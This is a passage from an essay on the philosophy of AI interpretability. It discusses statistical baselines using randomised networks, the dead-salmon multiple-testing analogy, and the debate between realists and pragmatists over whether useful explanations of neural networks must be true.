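Another objection is that a description can work on known cases and fail unnoticed on others. It may seem useful because the method that produced it would find a useful-looking description in any network.

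The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 locations and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, we should expect about 50.

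The paper describes a similar result with BERT, an early language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and compared its activations with each review's sentiment, positive or negative. Several combinations of activations had nominally significant correlations with sentiment, and a simple probe predicted it better than chance. A correction for multiple tests should remove the weak correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even random weights preserve some information about the words, but it doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

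The proposed remedy is to analyse randomised networks with the same method and compare the scores. If a trained network scores higher than all of B random versions, the p-value (the probability of doing so by luck if the trained network were no different from them) is 1/(B + 1). With 20 random versions, that is 1/21, or just under 5%. The size of the difference also matters, since a probe's 85% accuracy is less impressive if the random versions average 80%. The researchers report that this test removed some false discoveries from probing studies and considerably reduced the size of other effects.

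Other comparisons answer more specific questions:

- randomising one block of layers shows whether the result depends on what that block learned
- shuffling the labels shows whether the method could fit arbitrary labels
- using a partly trained network shows when in training the result appears

Many of these tests don't require retraining the network, so researchers can use them on large models.

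If an explanation scores better on a trained network than on random ones, training produced something the method responds to. This doesn't show that the proposed algorithm is right, because a different algorithm might score better by the same margin. Researchers also have to test their explanation against specific alternatives. For the direction in GPT-2's block of neurons, one suitable alternative is that the intervention activates a dormant pathway. Comparison with a random network couldn't settle whether it does, but removing the disconnected part of the direction gives some evidence.

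*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the same tests to people who care only about usefulness, because a method can appear useful by luck. It also gives realists a reason to adopt them, since nobody can claim to have found the true algorithm if the evidence fits several. But the tests can't guarantee success on kinds of input that nobody thought to include. Pragmatists can rightly point out that no other account of explanation provides that guarantee either, but someone trying to rule out a hidden behaviour still has to say which inputs the evidence covers.

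### Whether usefulness depends on truth

Realists can also ask pragmatists why some descriptions are useful. If a description lets us predict and control a network, the natural explanation is that it is at least partly true of how the network works. Pragmatists would then be relying on truth, which they claim their account doesn't need.

The dormant pathway shows that this is only partly right. A successful intervention must have some explanation, but it may not be the one that led the researcher to try it. In the two-dimensional example, copying the diagonal changes the answer because q can influence a later layer. But a researcher would probably say, incorrectly, that the layer stores the order of the names along the diagonal and that the network uses it.

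Van Fraassen gave a different reply about science in general. Scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no miracle that the surviving ones succeed. This reply fits interpretability well, because a search by gradient descent tries a huge number of directions and keeps those that produce the desired effect. That selection is enough to explain why they produce it, even when the algorithm assigned to them is wrong. Wu and colleagues give an example from the original paper's experiments on factual recall, in which the search used a single pair of facts for each direction. A direction that makes the model give the other fact's answer fits an algorithm that always returns that answer, and such an algorithm does not explain how the model recalls facts.

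Selection explains much less of a description's success when the description predicts something that wasn't used to choose it. For instance, the variables that Huang and colleagues located also helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on new inputs. This is good evidence that the description has captured part of the mechanism, and a pragmatist has no reason to deny that. But the evidence supports every description that makes the same prediction, so it doesn't establish the uniqueness that Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim.
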